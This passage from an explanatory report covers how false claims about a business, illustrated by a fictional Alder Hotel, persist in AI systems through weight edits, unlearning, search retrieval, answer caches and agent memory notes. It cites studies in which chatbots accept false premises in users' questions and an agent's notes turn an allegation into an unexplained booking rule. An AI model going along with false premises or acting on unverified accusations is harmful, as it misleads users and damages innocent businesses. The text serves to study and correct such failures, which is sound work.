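
$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk^*)\,(C^{-1}k^*)^{\mathsf T}}{(C^{-1}k^*)^{\mathsf T}k^*}$$

Here W is the old grid of weights and W′ is the new one. Wk\* is the value that the layer currently gives for the subject, so v\* − Wk\* is the change needed. C summarises which patterns are common among keys. It equals KKᵀ, where K is a collection of keys estimated from Wikipedia text and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. C⁻¹, the inverse of C, steers the edit away from common patterns to protect other facts. The bottom of the fraction is a number that scales the edit so that W′k\* equals exactly v\*.

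The method needs a subject, a relation and an answer, such as "Pierre Curie", "works in" and "medicine". This suits correcting a wrong date or owner. It is awkward for correcting a false claim that a company was sued, because the correct answer to "Who sued the Alder Hotel?" is "nobody".

### What an edit does to a similar name

The edit also changes the layer's output for every other company whose key overlaps with k\*. For another key k, the output changes by

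$$(v^* - Wk^*)\cdot\frac{(C^{-1}k^*)^{\mathsf T}k}{(C^{-1}k^*)^{\mathsf T}k^*}$$

If C is the identity matrix, which leaves every key unchanged, and all keys have length 1, the fraction becomes k\*ᵀk, the overlap between the two keys. This overlap is 1 for identical keys and 0 for keys with nothing in common.

Suppose the layer's value is a single number, where 5 strongly suggests a lawsuit and 0 suggests none. The weights are W = (5, 2.5). The Alder Hotel's key is (1, 0) and the Alder House Hotel's is (0.6, 0.8), so the keys overlap by 0.6. To reduce the Alder Hotel's value from 5 to 0, the developer changes the weights to (0, 2.5).

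| Company | Key | Value before | Value after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder Hotel, which nobody has sued | (1, 0) | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| Alder House Hotel, which guests did sue | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 2 | −3 |

The second hotel receives 0.6 of the change, so the edit corrects the false claim about the Alder Hotel but weakens the model's knowledge of the real lawsuit. If a developer strengthened the true claim about Alder House, the Alder Hotel's value would also rise.

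Real keys contain thousands of numbers, C is not the identity matrix, and later layers affect the answer, so the actual effect could be larger or smaller. C also reflects the subjects that are common on Wikipedia, so it may do little to protect a small hotel. Companies with similar names may well have overlapping keys, because ROME reads each key at the end of the name and both of these names end in "Hotel". A developer that edits a model for one company should therefore test what the model then writes about companies with similar names, including about any true allegations against them.

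### How well editing works

In ROME's first tests, Meng and colleagues made 7,500 separate edits to GPT-2 XL, each replacing a true fact with a false one. The edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 100% of cases for the original wording and 96.4% for paraphrases. For related subjects that should have kept the old answer, it gave that answer the higher probability in 75.4% of cases, down from 78.1% before the edits. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced that figure to 40.4%.

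These scores only compare the probabilities of two answers, so an edited model can score well and still write false statements in longer text. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. An edit that removes one false claim about a company could likewise lead the model to generate another.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested whether models also update the facts that follow from an edit. If a model learns that a footballer has changed clubs, for example, it should also update the league he plays in. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, covers several thousand edits with six kinds of test:

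- whether logical consequences hold, such as siblings sharing a mother
- whether the model can combine the new fact with what it knows about the new answer
- whether it can do the same starting from another subject, such as a company that the person founded
- whether the edit works for the subject's other names
- whether other correct answers to the same question survive
- whether unrelated facts about the subject stay the same.

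The test included only edits that had worked and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand, yet average accuracy was only 38% to 66%, depending on the model. Edits carried over well to a subject's other names, with at least 86.8% accuracy, which would help a business that trades under several names. Accuracy was much lower on the logical consequences of an edited fact. For popular subjects, GPT-J edited with ROME got only 5.5% of these right. Giving the model the new fact in its prompt worked better overall than changing its weights.

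Later work has not removed this weakness. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) reports that models still learn the edited fact significantly better than they handle related ones. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) warns that models may also apply an edit too broadly. For example, a model taught that the Alder Hotel faces no lawsuit might deny a real one that a guest files next year.

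*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun et al., 2025) reports that early tests also made editing look better than it would in normal use. Many tests fed the model the correct answer word by word as it wrote, so an early mistake could not lead to further ones. They also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer. One edited model correctly gave "April 1st" as the end of April Fools' Day, but then continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". In such tests, an answer that began "No lawsuit" and went on to describe an invented settlement could have passed.

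Yang and colleagues let the models write freely until they stopped and had another language model judge the answers. On questions that Llama-2-7b-chat had originally got wrong, six editing methods succeeded only 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% in earlier research. They also made 1,000 edits one after another, as a developer handling many complaints might. ROME's results on their set of real-world questions were:

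| Model | One edit, old test | One edit, free writing | After 1,000 edits, free writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 95.5% | 58.5% | 0.1% |
| Mistral-7b | 84.5% | 55.5% | 0.1% |
| Llama-3-8b | 98.7% | 69.1% | 0.1% |

A form of fine-tuning confined to part of the model lasted better. After 1,000 edits to Llama-2-7b-chat, 53.1% still worked, but the edited model scored only 7.2% on unrelated questions. These models are small and fairly old, and Cohen and colleagues found that editing worked better on larger models. However, Slocum and colleagues got poor results with AlphaEdit on a model about ten times larger, which suggests that size alone does not solve the problem.

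The usual tests for damage to other facts are also unreliable. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,000 questions from a popular dataset and found that, before any edit, Llama 3's answers agreed with the supposedly correct ones only about 33% of the time. Even when they agreed, a strict test passed just 0.5% of them, because the model worded its answers differently. Another common test is too lenient because it checks only whether the model has switched to one particular wrong answer. Liu and colleagues recommend comparing the model's probabilities before and after the edit. A developer could do this for questions about other hotels without knowing the correct answers.

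### Unlearning

*Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) defines unlearning as trying to remove particular knowledge from a model without significantly damaging the rest of it. Typically, the developer collects the texts that the model should forget and trains it to be less likely to produce them, while using other texts to preserve its general abilities.

If a blog invented a story about the Alder Hotel and other sites copied it, the developer could use those pages to remove the story from the model. If the model itself fabricated the allegation, the developer would have to use the model's own false answers, and the model might then repeat the allegation in different words. The method also removes a claim without replacing it, so a model that has lost one claim about the hotel's legal history may guess again unless it has also been trained to say that it does not know.

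Companies often round a model's weights before they use it, to save memory and money. This is called quantization, and it can undo unlearning. Suppose unlearning changes a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, and quantization rounds to the nearest 0.1. Both numbers become 0.5, so the change disappears. Mishra and Mehreen (2026) found in *QUAIL* that typical unlearning changes are too small to survive this kind of rounding.

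*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports that models kept about 13% of the original model's knowledge after unlearning, as measured on a benchmark of news articles. Compressing the models to 4 bits per weight, which allows only 16 levels, raised this to about 54%. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) found some recovery with every standard unlearning method it tested, although the increases it measured were much smaller, at 0.06 to 0.07. It also cites earlier work in which up to 83% of the knowledge returned.

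Several newer methods resist compression better. Mishra and Mehreen train the model until its outputs for the forgotten examples differ from the original ones by at least half a rounding step, and report that this works under 4-bit compression, including on a dataset of Twitter misinformation. In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) leave the original weights unchanged and put the change into a small set of added weights, called an adapter, where it is large enough to survive compression. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery of the forgotten information at 8 or 4 bits.

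The results can still depend on the material. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), compression took 5.4 points off one model's remaining knowledge of the books it was supposed to forget, but added 9.4 points to another's knowledge of news articles, raising it to 28.8. A developer therefore needs to test both the original model and the compressed version that customers use.

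Further training can also restore a claim. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* notes that many researchers have recovered supposedly forgotten knowledge with simple processing or light attacks. One known attack is to train the model briefly on a few related texts, after which it may recall forgotten material that those texts did not contain. A travel company could accidentally restore a claim this way by training a corrected model on its collection of hotel news.

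Edits lose their effect in a similar way. When Yang and colleagues edited a model in five batches of 20 facts, the first batch worked well initially, but its success fell sharply as they added the others. A developer that corrects a claim about the Alder Hotel should therefore retest the correction after each later update.

### Closed models, downloadable models and their descendants

Only the developer can change the weights of closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT. This makes a correction easier to distribute, since the developer can replace the model on its own servers. But developers often keep older versions available for business customers whose software depends on them, and they have to correct each one separately or shut it down. The company that complained can't inspect the weights, so it has to judge the correction from the model's answers.

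Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computers and modify it. The developer can publish a corrected version but can't make people install it. Users can also undo some corrections. ROME changes a grid of weights by adding the product of one column and one row of numbers. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how this pattern can help identify edited models and the facts that were changed. People could use such methods to find malicious edits, but also to remove legitimate corrections.

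Grafting may make corrections easier to share. Nutter and colleagues could train one change on an early version of a model and add it to later versions from the same line, at every stage of post-training they tested. A developer could perhaps publish a small correction file for everyone who uses a model from that line. Nutter and colleagues did not test corrections about companies, and results might differ on a model that a user has heavily altered.

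A model that learned from another model's outputs is harder to correct. Suppose a startup asks a large model thousands of questions about hotels and trains a smaller model on the answers, one of which repeats the false claim about the Alder Hotel. The smaller model has its own weights, so correcting the large model doesn't change them, and a correction file for the large model would probably not fit the smaller one. The startup would have to remove the false answer from its training data and retrain, or correct its model separately, but the hotel may never learn that the smaller model exists.

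### One correction against thousands

A large developer can afford a single correction. Slocum and colleagues needed 40,000 synthetic documents and a training run for each fact. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained a separate model for each of 25 facts, using 10,000 documents per fact. At 10,000 documents per correction, 1,000 companies with one complaint each would require 10 million documents, and the developer would have to combine all the corrections in one model.

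A model can take on multiple corrections on a small scale. In another experiment, Slocum and colleagues taught 20 false facts and 20 true ones to a single model with 8 billion weights. Making thousands of corrections is probably harder, given that ROME collapsed after 1,000 edits. In Yang and colleagues' tests, making edits together instead of one at a time helped one method, but no method tested this way reached 30% success with 1,000 edits.

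A developer that receives many complaints would probably do better to save the corrections for its next major training run and use an output filter or retrieved text in the meantime. It could also train the model to admit ignorance about obscure companies. A model that answered "I don't know of any lawsuit against this hotel" whenever it lacked good evidence could avoid false allegations against thousands of businesses, including those that have never complained.

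## Correcting answers built from search results and caches

An AI search service can give an accurate answer about the Alder Hotel even if its model would give the false one without searching, because the model reads retrieved pages before it writes. For the same reason, the model may still repeat the allegation from a retrieved page after a developer has corrected its weights. Whoever handles the hotel's complaint has to work out which part of the search process went wrong.

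### From the search box to the stored answer

When a customer starts typing the hotel's name, the search box suggests "Alder Hotel lawsuit", much as Google's allegedly did for Wolf River Electric. If the customer clicks the suggestion, they send a query that already hints that the hotel is guilty.

The system then turns the query into several searches. Search Engine Journal reports that Google's query fan-out runs them all at once. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT rewrites the question into one or more targeted queries, reviews the results and may then send more specific ones. It may also use memories it has saved about the user. If a customer once mentioned using a wheelchair, a neutral question about the Alder Hotel could become a search about wheelchair access, which might bring up the story about Alder House.

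The searches return pages from an index that may belong to another company. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu*, ChatGPT may send queries to Microsoft's Bing. The hotel could therefore complain to OpenAI about a page that only Microsoft can remove from the index. The owner may also struggle to find the page. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains cited in AI Overviews did not appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same search.

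Next, the system selects passages for the model to read. A paragraph from the middle of the Alder House story might refer only to "the hotel", without the name that would have prevented the mix-up. The model writes its answer from these passages. The system then attaches links and may store the finished answer for reuse.

Neither Google nor OpenAI explains in its guides how it chooses passages, or whether and for how long it reuses finished answers. Google's *AI features and your website* describes only in general terms when AI Overviews appear. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) notes that outsiders cannot know exactly what text Google's model receives. That text may include parts of a page that the link does not point to, or pages that the overview does not list.

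### Leading questions

A question that presupposes guilt can affect what a system finds and what it concludes. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) gave models a search tool and small collections of invented documents, and asked them questions such as who had written a set of tables. In some runs, the user also suggested a wrong name and asked the model to check it.

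Nine models produced usable results. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss of accuracy. The other six did worse when the user suggested a wrong name:

| Model | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Fall in runs where the search returned contrary evidence | Fall in runs where the model opened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
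| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The two GPT models ran searches that returned less contrary evidence. Qwen3-Next usually still found that evidence but often didn't open it. The other three models mostly opened it and still gave more wrong answers. A page correcting the claim about the Alder Hotel could fail in any of these ways. The experiment used a simple keyword search, which favours documents that contain the suggested name, so a commercial search engine might return more contrary evidence.

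Commercial chatbots have the same weakness. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them on multiple-choice questions about recent news in February 2026. The chatbots got 88% to 96% right. When the researchers altered one detail in each question to make its premise false, accuracy fell to between 19% and 70%. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 20%. Suzgun and colleagues call this sycophancy at the retrieval level, meaning that the model treats the user's facts as true and searches for information that fits them.

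Claude 4.5 Sonnet detected 78% of the false premises but chose the right answer only 46% of the time. For the Alder Hotel, detecting the false premise would matter more than choosing the right answer, because a customer who reads "I found no lawsuit against this hotel" doesn't need to learn who sued Alder House.

Models are less likely to challenge a false claim when the question asserts it more strongly. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) wrote questions about some 13,000 claims at five levels of strength, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations. Models that reason before answering failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims overall, and 37% to 70% at the strongest level. An agent told to "summarise the discrimination case against the Alder Hotel, with sources" is therefore more likely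 to get a false answer than a customer who asks whether the hotel is accessible. None of these experiments used a bare search such as "Alder Hotel lawsuit", which may have a weaker effect because it hints at a lawsuit without asserting one.

In *FramingQA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) rephrased questions about 756 cases in law, finance, medicine and robotics, producing 54,756 versions. Models that scored well on average still often changed their answers when only the wording changed. An operator that tests only one phrasing of the hotel's question therefore learns little about how the model answers other phrasings.

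Telling models to look for contrary evidence makes some more accurate and others less so. When Xiao and Yu added this instruction, GLM-5's accuracy rose by 30.1 points and Qwen3-Next's by 23.0. MiniMax opened contrary evidence more often but became 10.5 points less accurate. An operator would need to test the instruction on its own model before relying on it.

### Pages about another company

In Suzgun and colleagues' main test, more than 70% of errors arose because the chatbot retrieved the wrong source or failed to retrieve relevant content. The wrong source often covered a similar topic with different details, as the Alder House story does. Models can also combine facts from a single document incorrectly. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) gives an example in which a model merged unrelated facts about two defendants.

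*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) distinguishes this problem from misinformation. A search for Michael Jordan may return accurate pages about a basketball player and a professor, along with an inaccurate page about the basketball player. The system should give a separate answer for each man and reject the inaccurate page. If a system instead judges which Alder page is more credible, it may choose the newspaper's accurate story and apply it to the wrong hotel.

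One remedy is to store information separately for each company. *MES-RAG* describes a system that identifies the entity a question concerns and what the user wants to know, then searches only that entity's records. This would keep the lawsuit out of answers about the Alder Hotel, provided the system had filed the newspaper story under the right hotel.

A system can also tell the user that the name is ambiguous. In *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026), the system gives a short answer for each candidate if there are two or three, lists only the names if there are four to eight, and asks what the user means if there are more. For this question, a system could say that it found no lawsuit against the Alder Hotel, and that guests have sued the Alder House Hotel, a separate business in another town.

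Such an answer protects the Alder Hotel without hiding the real lawsuit, but people who had never heard of the lawsuit now read about it beside the hotel's name. An operator could limit this by adding the comparison only when the user asks about complaints or legal trouble. For agents that take actions, *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) also recognises cases where only the user can settle which entity is meant, so the safe behaviour is to ask.

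### Links that do not support the sentence

The page linked beside an accusation often doesn't contain it, even though the link suggests that someone has reported it. Webb's analysis covers 1,609 AI Overviews from the Oumi test, all written by Gemini 3. Only 39% were both correct and fully supported by the cited sources. Of 4,876 individual claims, 67% had support.

Xu and colleagues found support for 89% of claims, probably in part because they checked the full text of every cited page, while Oumi used only the passages that Google's links pointed to. The two analyses also used different questions.

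Medical answers have a similar problem. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined 24,060 statements in 3,474 medical AI Overviews and found that 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. The cited pages supported an estimated 56.7% of the cited statements that the researchers could check, with a margin of error from 45.3% to 68.6%.

The links may also leave out pages that influenced the answer. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) cites earlier research in which assistants fetched many pages but cited few. The Alder Hotel could persuade the publisher of every linked page to add a clarification and still miss the page that caused the error. Only the operator can check for unlinked pages, and it needs a record of the pages the model received to do so.

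### Why removing a page may not be enough

Suppose instead that a blogger invented the lawsuit and agrees to delete the post. The search index keeps its copy until the search company's software revisits the address, and an AI service may hold another copy in its own cache.

Other sites may have repeated the blogger's story, and a Facebook post that did so could replace the deleted page as a source. Facebook was the second most common source and Reddit the fourth among 5,380 sources cited in the AI Overviews that Oumi examined, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*.

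Answers can also keep linking to pages that have disappeared. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) describes an audit that could not collect text from 27.1% of the cited addresses. That figure includes inaccessible pages and pages without text as well as deleted ones, so it does not show how often AI answers rely on deleted material. But a dead link beside an accusation is a good reason to ask the operator whether the answer relies on an old copy of the page.

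If no page made the claim, removing a source page can make the error harder to detect. Without the newspaper's story about Alder House, a reviewer could no longer check which hotel the guests sued.

### When retrieved text contradicts the weights

Recent models usually answer from the text in their prompt, even when it is false. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked five models 450 factual questions, such as who directed a certain film, and placed a sentence with a false answer before each one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%.

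The models followed the sentence less often when they saw it after answering the question themselves. In this version of the test, Claude followed it 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. The models also followed the sentence less often when it contradicted a well-known fact than an obscure one. In the same version, Llama 4 Maverick accepted the new answer for 84.6% of the least-known subjects but only 53.8% of the best-known.

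Few training texts mention a small hotel, so an accurate retrieved page should easily override a false association in the model's weights, but a false page should override an accurate one just as easily. Retraining the model to distinguish the two Alder hotels will therefore not protect a search service that still retrieves the blogger's invented story.

The operator's instructions also matter. Models followed the document almost every time when Jeripity Venkata told them to answer only from it, but between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model, when told to use their own knowledge. An operator that wants retrieved pages to correct a model's answers should therefore tell the model to rely on those pages.

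Claims about legal disputes may be harder to correct than film credits. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models were hardest to persuade about facts that change over time or that people dispute, and facts about a lawsuit can fall into both groups. Jeripity Venkata found that models were no harder to persuade about subjects whose records on Wikidata, a public database, had been edited more often, but most questions in that test were about stable facts.

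The supplied text also has to make sense as a whole. Jeripity Venkata discusses earlier experiments in which researchers swapped names in existing passages, and models ignored the altered text about 47% of the time. With fluent, newly written passages, models accepted the new information about 96% of the time. If a newspaper replaces a hotel's name in one sentence but leaves the wrong address and owner elsewhere, the model may receive a similarly inconsistent text.

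### Whether a correction page is found and believed

The Alder Hotel could publish its own correction. To appear in Google's AI answers, the page must be in the search index and eligible for a text extract in ordinary results. The site must also be included in AI features through Search Console, Google's service for website owners. Google does not require special files, markup or a particular style. It warns against making a separate page for every wording of a search, which can violate its spam rules if the aim is to manipulate results. For ChatGPT, the site must allow OpenAI's search crawler, but OpenAI does not guarantee that any page will appear.

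If the page avoids the word "lawsuit", a search for "Alder Hotel lawsuit" may miss it. If the page repeats the allegation in a headline, the system may select the headline without the denial. A sentence such as "The lawsuit over disabled access concerns the Alder House Hotel, a separate business" would match the search and make sense on its own.

A model's answer depends partly on who published the pages it draws on. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 downloadable models pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, organisations and places, each attributed to an invented source. The models generally chose facts from government sources over those from newspapers, and facts from newspapers over those from individuals and social media users. But repeating a claim from a less credible source could make the models choose it instead. Several copies of a blogger's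 story might therefore outweigh one court document.

Schuster and colleagues did not test company websites. A model might reasonably treat a company's denial as self-interested, so a court record or a newspaper report would probably be more persuasive. Further training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the models' original preferences among sources, but only an operator can apply it.

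The order of search results also affects models' answers. In another of Xiao and Yu's experiments, each first page of results contained one document supporting the right answer and one supporting the wrong answer. When the wrong one came first, nine of the ten models chose the wrong answer more often, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. When the researchers gave the models all the evidence in full, they detected an order effect in only one. An operator could therefore reduce the problem by making the model read every relevant page before it answers.

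A model may answer a leading question incorrectly even when it retrieves an accurate page. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) found that when health questions contained a false presupposition, models often went along with it despite having helpful documents.

The Alder Hotel's correction may be most useful in the newspaper story itself, because the system already retrieves that page and models tend to treat newspapers as reliable. The hotel could ask the editor to add a note near the top that the Alder House Hotel has no connection with the Alder Hotel. The newspaper made no mistake and has no duty to help, but the note would not weaken its story. AI systems can use this kind of information. In the Munich case, Google's later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the other business.

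### Answers reused from a cache

An operator may correct every page and still serve the old answer from a cache. A semantic cache converts each question into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. It compares a new question, q, with a stored one, k, by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. A cosine of 1 means that they point in the same direction. The cache reuses the stored answer if

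$$\cos(E(k),E(q)) \ge \tau \quad\text{and}\quad \text{age of the answer} < T$$

where E is the embedding, τ is the similarity threshold and T is the expiry time.

Suppose a travel site uses a similarity threshold of 0.90 and an expiry time of 24 hours. One customer asks, "Is the Alder Hotel accessible?" The system writes the false answer and stores it as entry A. Another customer asks, "Does the Alder Hotel turn away disabled guests?" The similarity to entry A is 0.77, so the system searches again, makes the same mistake and stores it as entry B.

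The hotel complains about the first question. The operator fixes the search process and deletes entry A. When the owner repeats the question, the system writes an accurate answer, "There is no reported lawsuit against this hotel," and stores it as a new entry A. If the cache always uses the closest match, other customers now get these answers:

| Question | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Answer after the correction |
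|---|---|---|---|
| Is the Alder Hotel accessible? | 1.00 | 0.77 | Accurate, from the new entry A |
| Can wheelchair users stay at the Alder Hotel? | 0.93 | 0.95 | False, from entry B |
| Does the Alder Hotel turn away disabled guests? | 0.77 | 1.00 | False, from entry B |
| Is the Alder House Hotel accessible? | 0.97 | 0.75 | Wrong hotel, from the new entry A |

The owner's test succeeds, but two other wordings will keep producing the accusation until entry B expires. The correction also created a new error, because someone who asks about Alder House now reads that there is no lawsuit.

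Raising the threshold cannot fix this. The Alder House question is more similar to entry A than the wheelchair question is, so any threshold low enough to match the wheelchair question to entry A also matches the Alder House question and returns an answer about the wrong hotel. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) states the general rule and notes that correct and incorrect matches commonly overlap in similarity, because a small change in wording can change the right answer while barely changing the embedding.

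Tests on real questions show how many usable answers a cache misses when the threshold is stricter. *TweakLLM* (2025) used pairs of similar questions from Quora. At a threshold of 0.70, about 10% of reused answers did not properly address the new question. At 0.97, one version of the cache made errors in about 3% of cases, but it recognised only about a fifth of the questions it could have answered. *A Generative Caching System for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the threshold should vary with the content. An operator could require a nearly exact match for questions about named businesses, or refuse to store any answer that contains an accusation. *Local-Splitter* (2026) describes a cache for coding agents with a similar "do not cache" option for sensitive requests.

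Some caches try to detect outdated answers by checking whether the source has changed. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) counts a reused answer as stale if the content at its source address has changed since the cache stored the answer. This would catch an answer based on a blog post that the author later corrected, but not the false answer about the Alder Hotel, because the newspaper's story is accurate and the newspaper has no reason to change it.

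To purge a false claim, the operator should search all stored answers for the company and the claim, not just for the question in the complaint. For the Alder Hotel, this includes answers to questions that never named it, such as "Which hotels in town are accessible?" The operator should update its stored pages before it deletes the answers, or the system may write the same false answer again from an old page. Operators that keep separate caches for different customers have to repeat the search in each one. Waiting for entries to expire is simpler, but the error will come back if the search process still produces it.

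### Blocking names, summaries and sentences

An operator that cannot find or fix the cause can suppress the output, most bluntly by blocking a name. In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT stopped with an error whenever it was about to write certain people's names. These people included Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom ChatGPT had falsely described as guilty in a bribery scandal he had helped expose, and Jonathan Turley, a law professor whom it had falsely accused of sexual harassment. ChatGPT also stopped at "David Mayer", a name that OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged by mistake.

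Such a filter blocks the false claim along with almost every other statement about the person and anyone with the same name. For a hotel, it would block the address, the prices and any recommendation, so customers would probably choose another hotel that the assistant could discuss.

A search company can instead switch off the AI summary for certain queries and leave the ordinary links. Google already shows summaries selectively. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found AI Overviews on 94.6% of queries from a set of requests for simple explanations, but on 17.4% of queries about Amazon products. In Xu and colleagues' sample, they appeared for 7.5% of politics searches, compared with 13.7% of all searches. Users can't switch the feature off, but Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* describes a "Web" filter that shows only links.

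If the operator switched off summaries for the search "Alder Hotel lawsuit", readers would lose little, since they could still open the newspaper story and see which hotel it concerns. But the answer to a search for "accessible hotels nearby" could still give the supposed lawsuit as a reason to avoid the Alder. The operator therefore also has to check answers for the false claim, whatever the customer searched for.

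A more precise method compares each draft answer with its sources before anyone sees it and removes accusations the sources do not support. The check has to confirm the company's full name and location, because otherwise it might accept a story about Alder House as support for a claim about the Alder Hotel. It also has to cover sentences without citations.

Checkers can also wrongly reject statements. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, the automatic checker was stricter than human reviewers. It rejected 52.9% of cited statements, but the corrected estimate was 43.3%. If that estimate is right, the checker wrongly rejected at least 9.6% of the cited statements. The margin of error is wide, however. Checkers also make mistakes when pages change. Xu and colleagues' checker rejected about half of the claims in the climate category, mostly because weather pages had changed between Google's answer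 and the researchers' visit.

Small error rates add up when a system checks every sentence. The median AI Overview in Xu and colleagues' sample contained 12 claims. If a checker wrongly rejects 2% of supported claims, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that a fully supported answer loses at least one claim is

$$1 - 0.98^{12} \approx 22\%$$

If the system applies the strict check only to accusations against named businesses, an answer with one accurate accusation has a 2% chance of losing it. The operator can then use a less strict check for opening hours and room sizes, where mistakes do less harm.

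| Measure | False claims it can miss | Accurate information it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Block the hotel's name | Misspellings and descriptions such as "the hotel by the station" | Everything about the hotel and others with the same name |
| Switch off summaries for certain searches | Other wordings, and searches that do not name the hotel | A summary of a real lawsuit filed later |
| Remove unsupported accusations | Claims that a source makes, and mix-ups the checker accepts | True accusations whose source the system did not retrieve |

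Legal pressure could push operators towards the broader measures. *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says About You* (Manic, 2026) predicts that AI search services will become more cautious after the Munich ruling and stop naming businesses whose identity is ambiguous. Nobody appears to have measured such an effect, but the incentive is plausible, since an operator gains very little from mentioning one small hotel and could be sued for confusing it with another.

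A business left out of an answer may be worse off than one that can point to a false statement. If the assistant leaves the Alder Hotel out of its recommendations, the owner has no sentence to quote in a complaint and may never learn why bookings fell. The Munich order forbids particular claims about the publishers and allows accurate ones, so it gives Google no reason to omit them entirely. An operator can comply with such an order by removing the accusation and leaving the rest of the answer in place, which keeps the hotel visible.

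## Correcting the notes that AI agents keep

A travel company's booking agent may keep avoiding the Alder Hotel even after every AI search service has stopped repeating the false claim about the lawsuit. The agent wrote notes when the services were still repeating the claim, and it now reads those notes instead of searching again. To correct them, someone has to find everything the agent wrote because of the claim, including notes that don't mention the hotel.

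### How one answer becomes four notes

*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes how products such as mem0, an open-source memory system, write notes. When new messages arrive, the software searches for related older notes and gives a language model the new messages, the older notes and a few recent messages. The model writes new notes, which may be summaries, extracted facts or updates to older facts. Later searches return these notes to the model, which writes further notes from them. In one experiment, a model wrote 967 notes from 2,795 messages.

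Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning*, mention an early system that also stored feedback as lessons for later tasks. The booking agent could get from the false answer to a list of recommended hotels like this:

| Name | What the agent writes | What it starts from |
|---|---|---|
| Search note | "AI search answer, 3 November: disabled guests have sued the Alder Hotel" | The false answer |
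| Discrimination note | "The Alder Hotel discriminates against disabled guests" | The search note |
| Booking rule | "Never book the Alder Hotel" | The discrimination note |
| Shared shortlist | "Accessible hotels in town: the Mill, the Crown, the Station Hotel" | The booking rule |

Each step makes the error harder to trace. The discrimination note records an allegation as fact, although even a real lawsuit wouldn't prove discrimination. The booking rule leaves out the reason, so the agent also applies it to customers who don't need an accessible room. The hotel's name doesn't appear on the shortlist, which the company's other agents use without having seen the false answer.

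Suppose the hotel complains and the travel company deletes the search note. The agent can still read its booking rule, so it won't book the hotel. An employee who searches the memory for "Alder" would miss the shortlist, and might mistakenly delete an accurate note about the lawsuit against the Alder House Hotel.

The hotel's owner sees only a drop in bookings, which could equally be due to a competitor cutting its prices or the season ending. Customers are unlikely to notice, because the agent offers them three suitable hotels.

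### What remains after a deletion

Ameur and colleagues planted 71 secrets, such as door codes, in ten long conversations and had a language model write notes about them. They then deleted the messages that contained the secrets, but someone with access to all the stored files could still recover 70 of the 71. Even when the researchers made the original messages unreadable everywhere, including in backups, that person could recover 67 secrets because the model had copied them into its notes.

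The hotel only needs the agent to stop using the allegation, so a copy in a backup does no harm unless somebody restores it, whereas a secret has to become unreadable even to a thief. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured how much outdated information an agent can still use, which is closer to the hotel's problem. The paper tested six memory systems, including mem0 and its competitor Zep, on records of agents using software tools. After a correction to one item, between 76.5% and 88.9% of the affected items remained available to the agent, depending on the system. At least 94% of the actions that followed still used invalid information.

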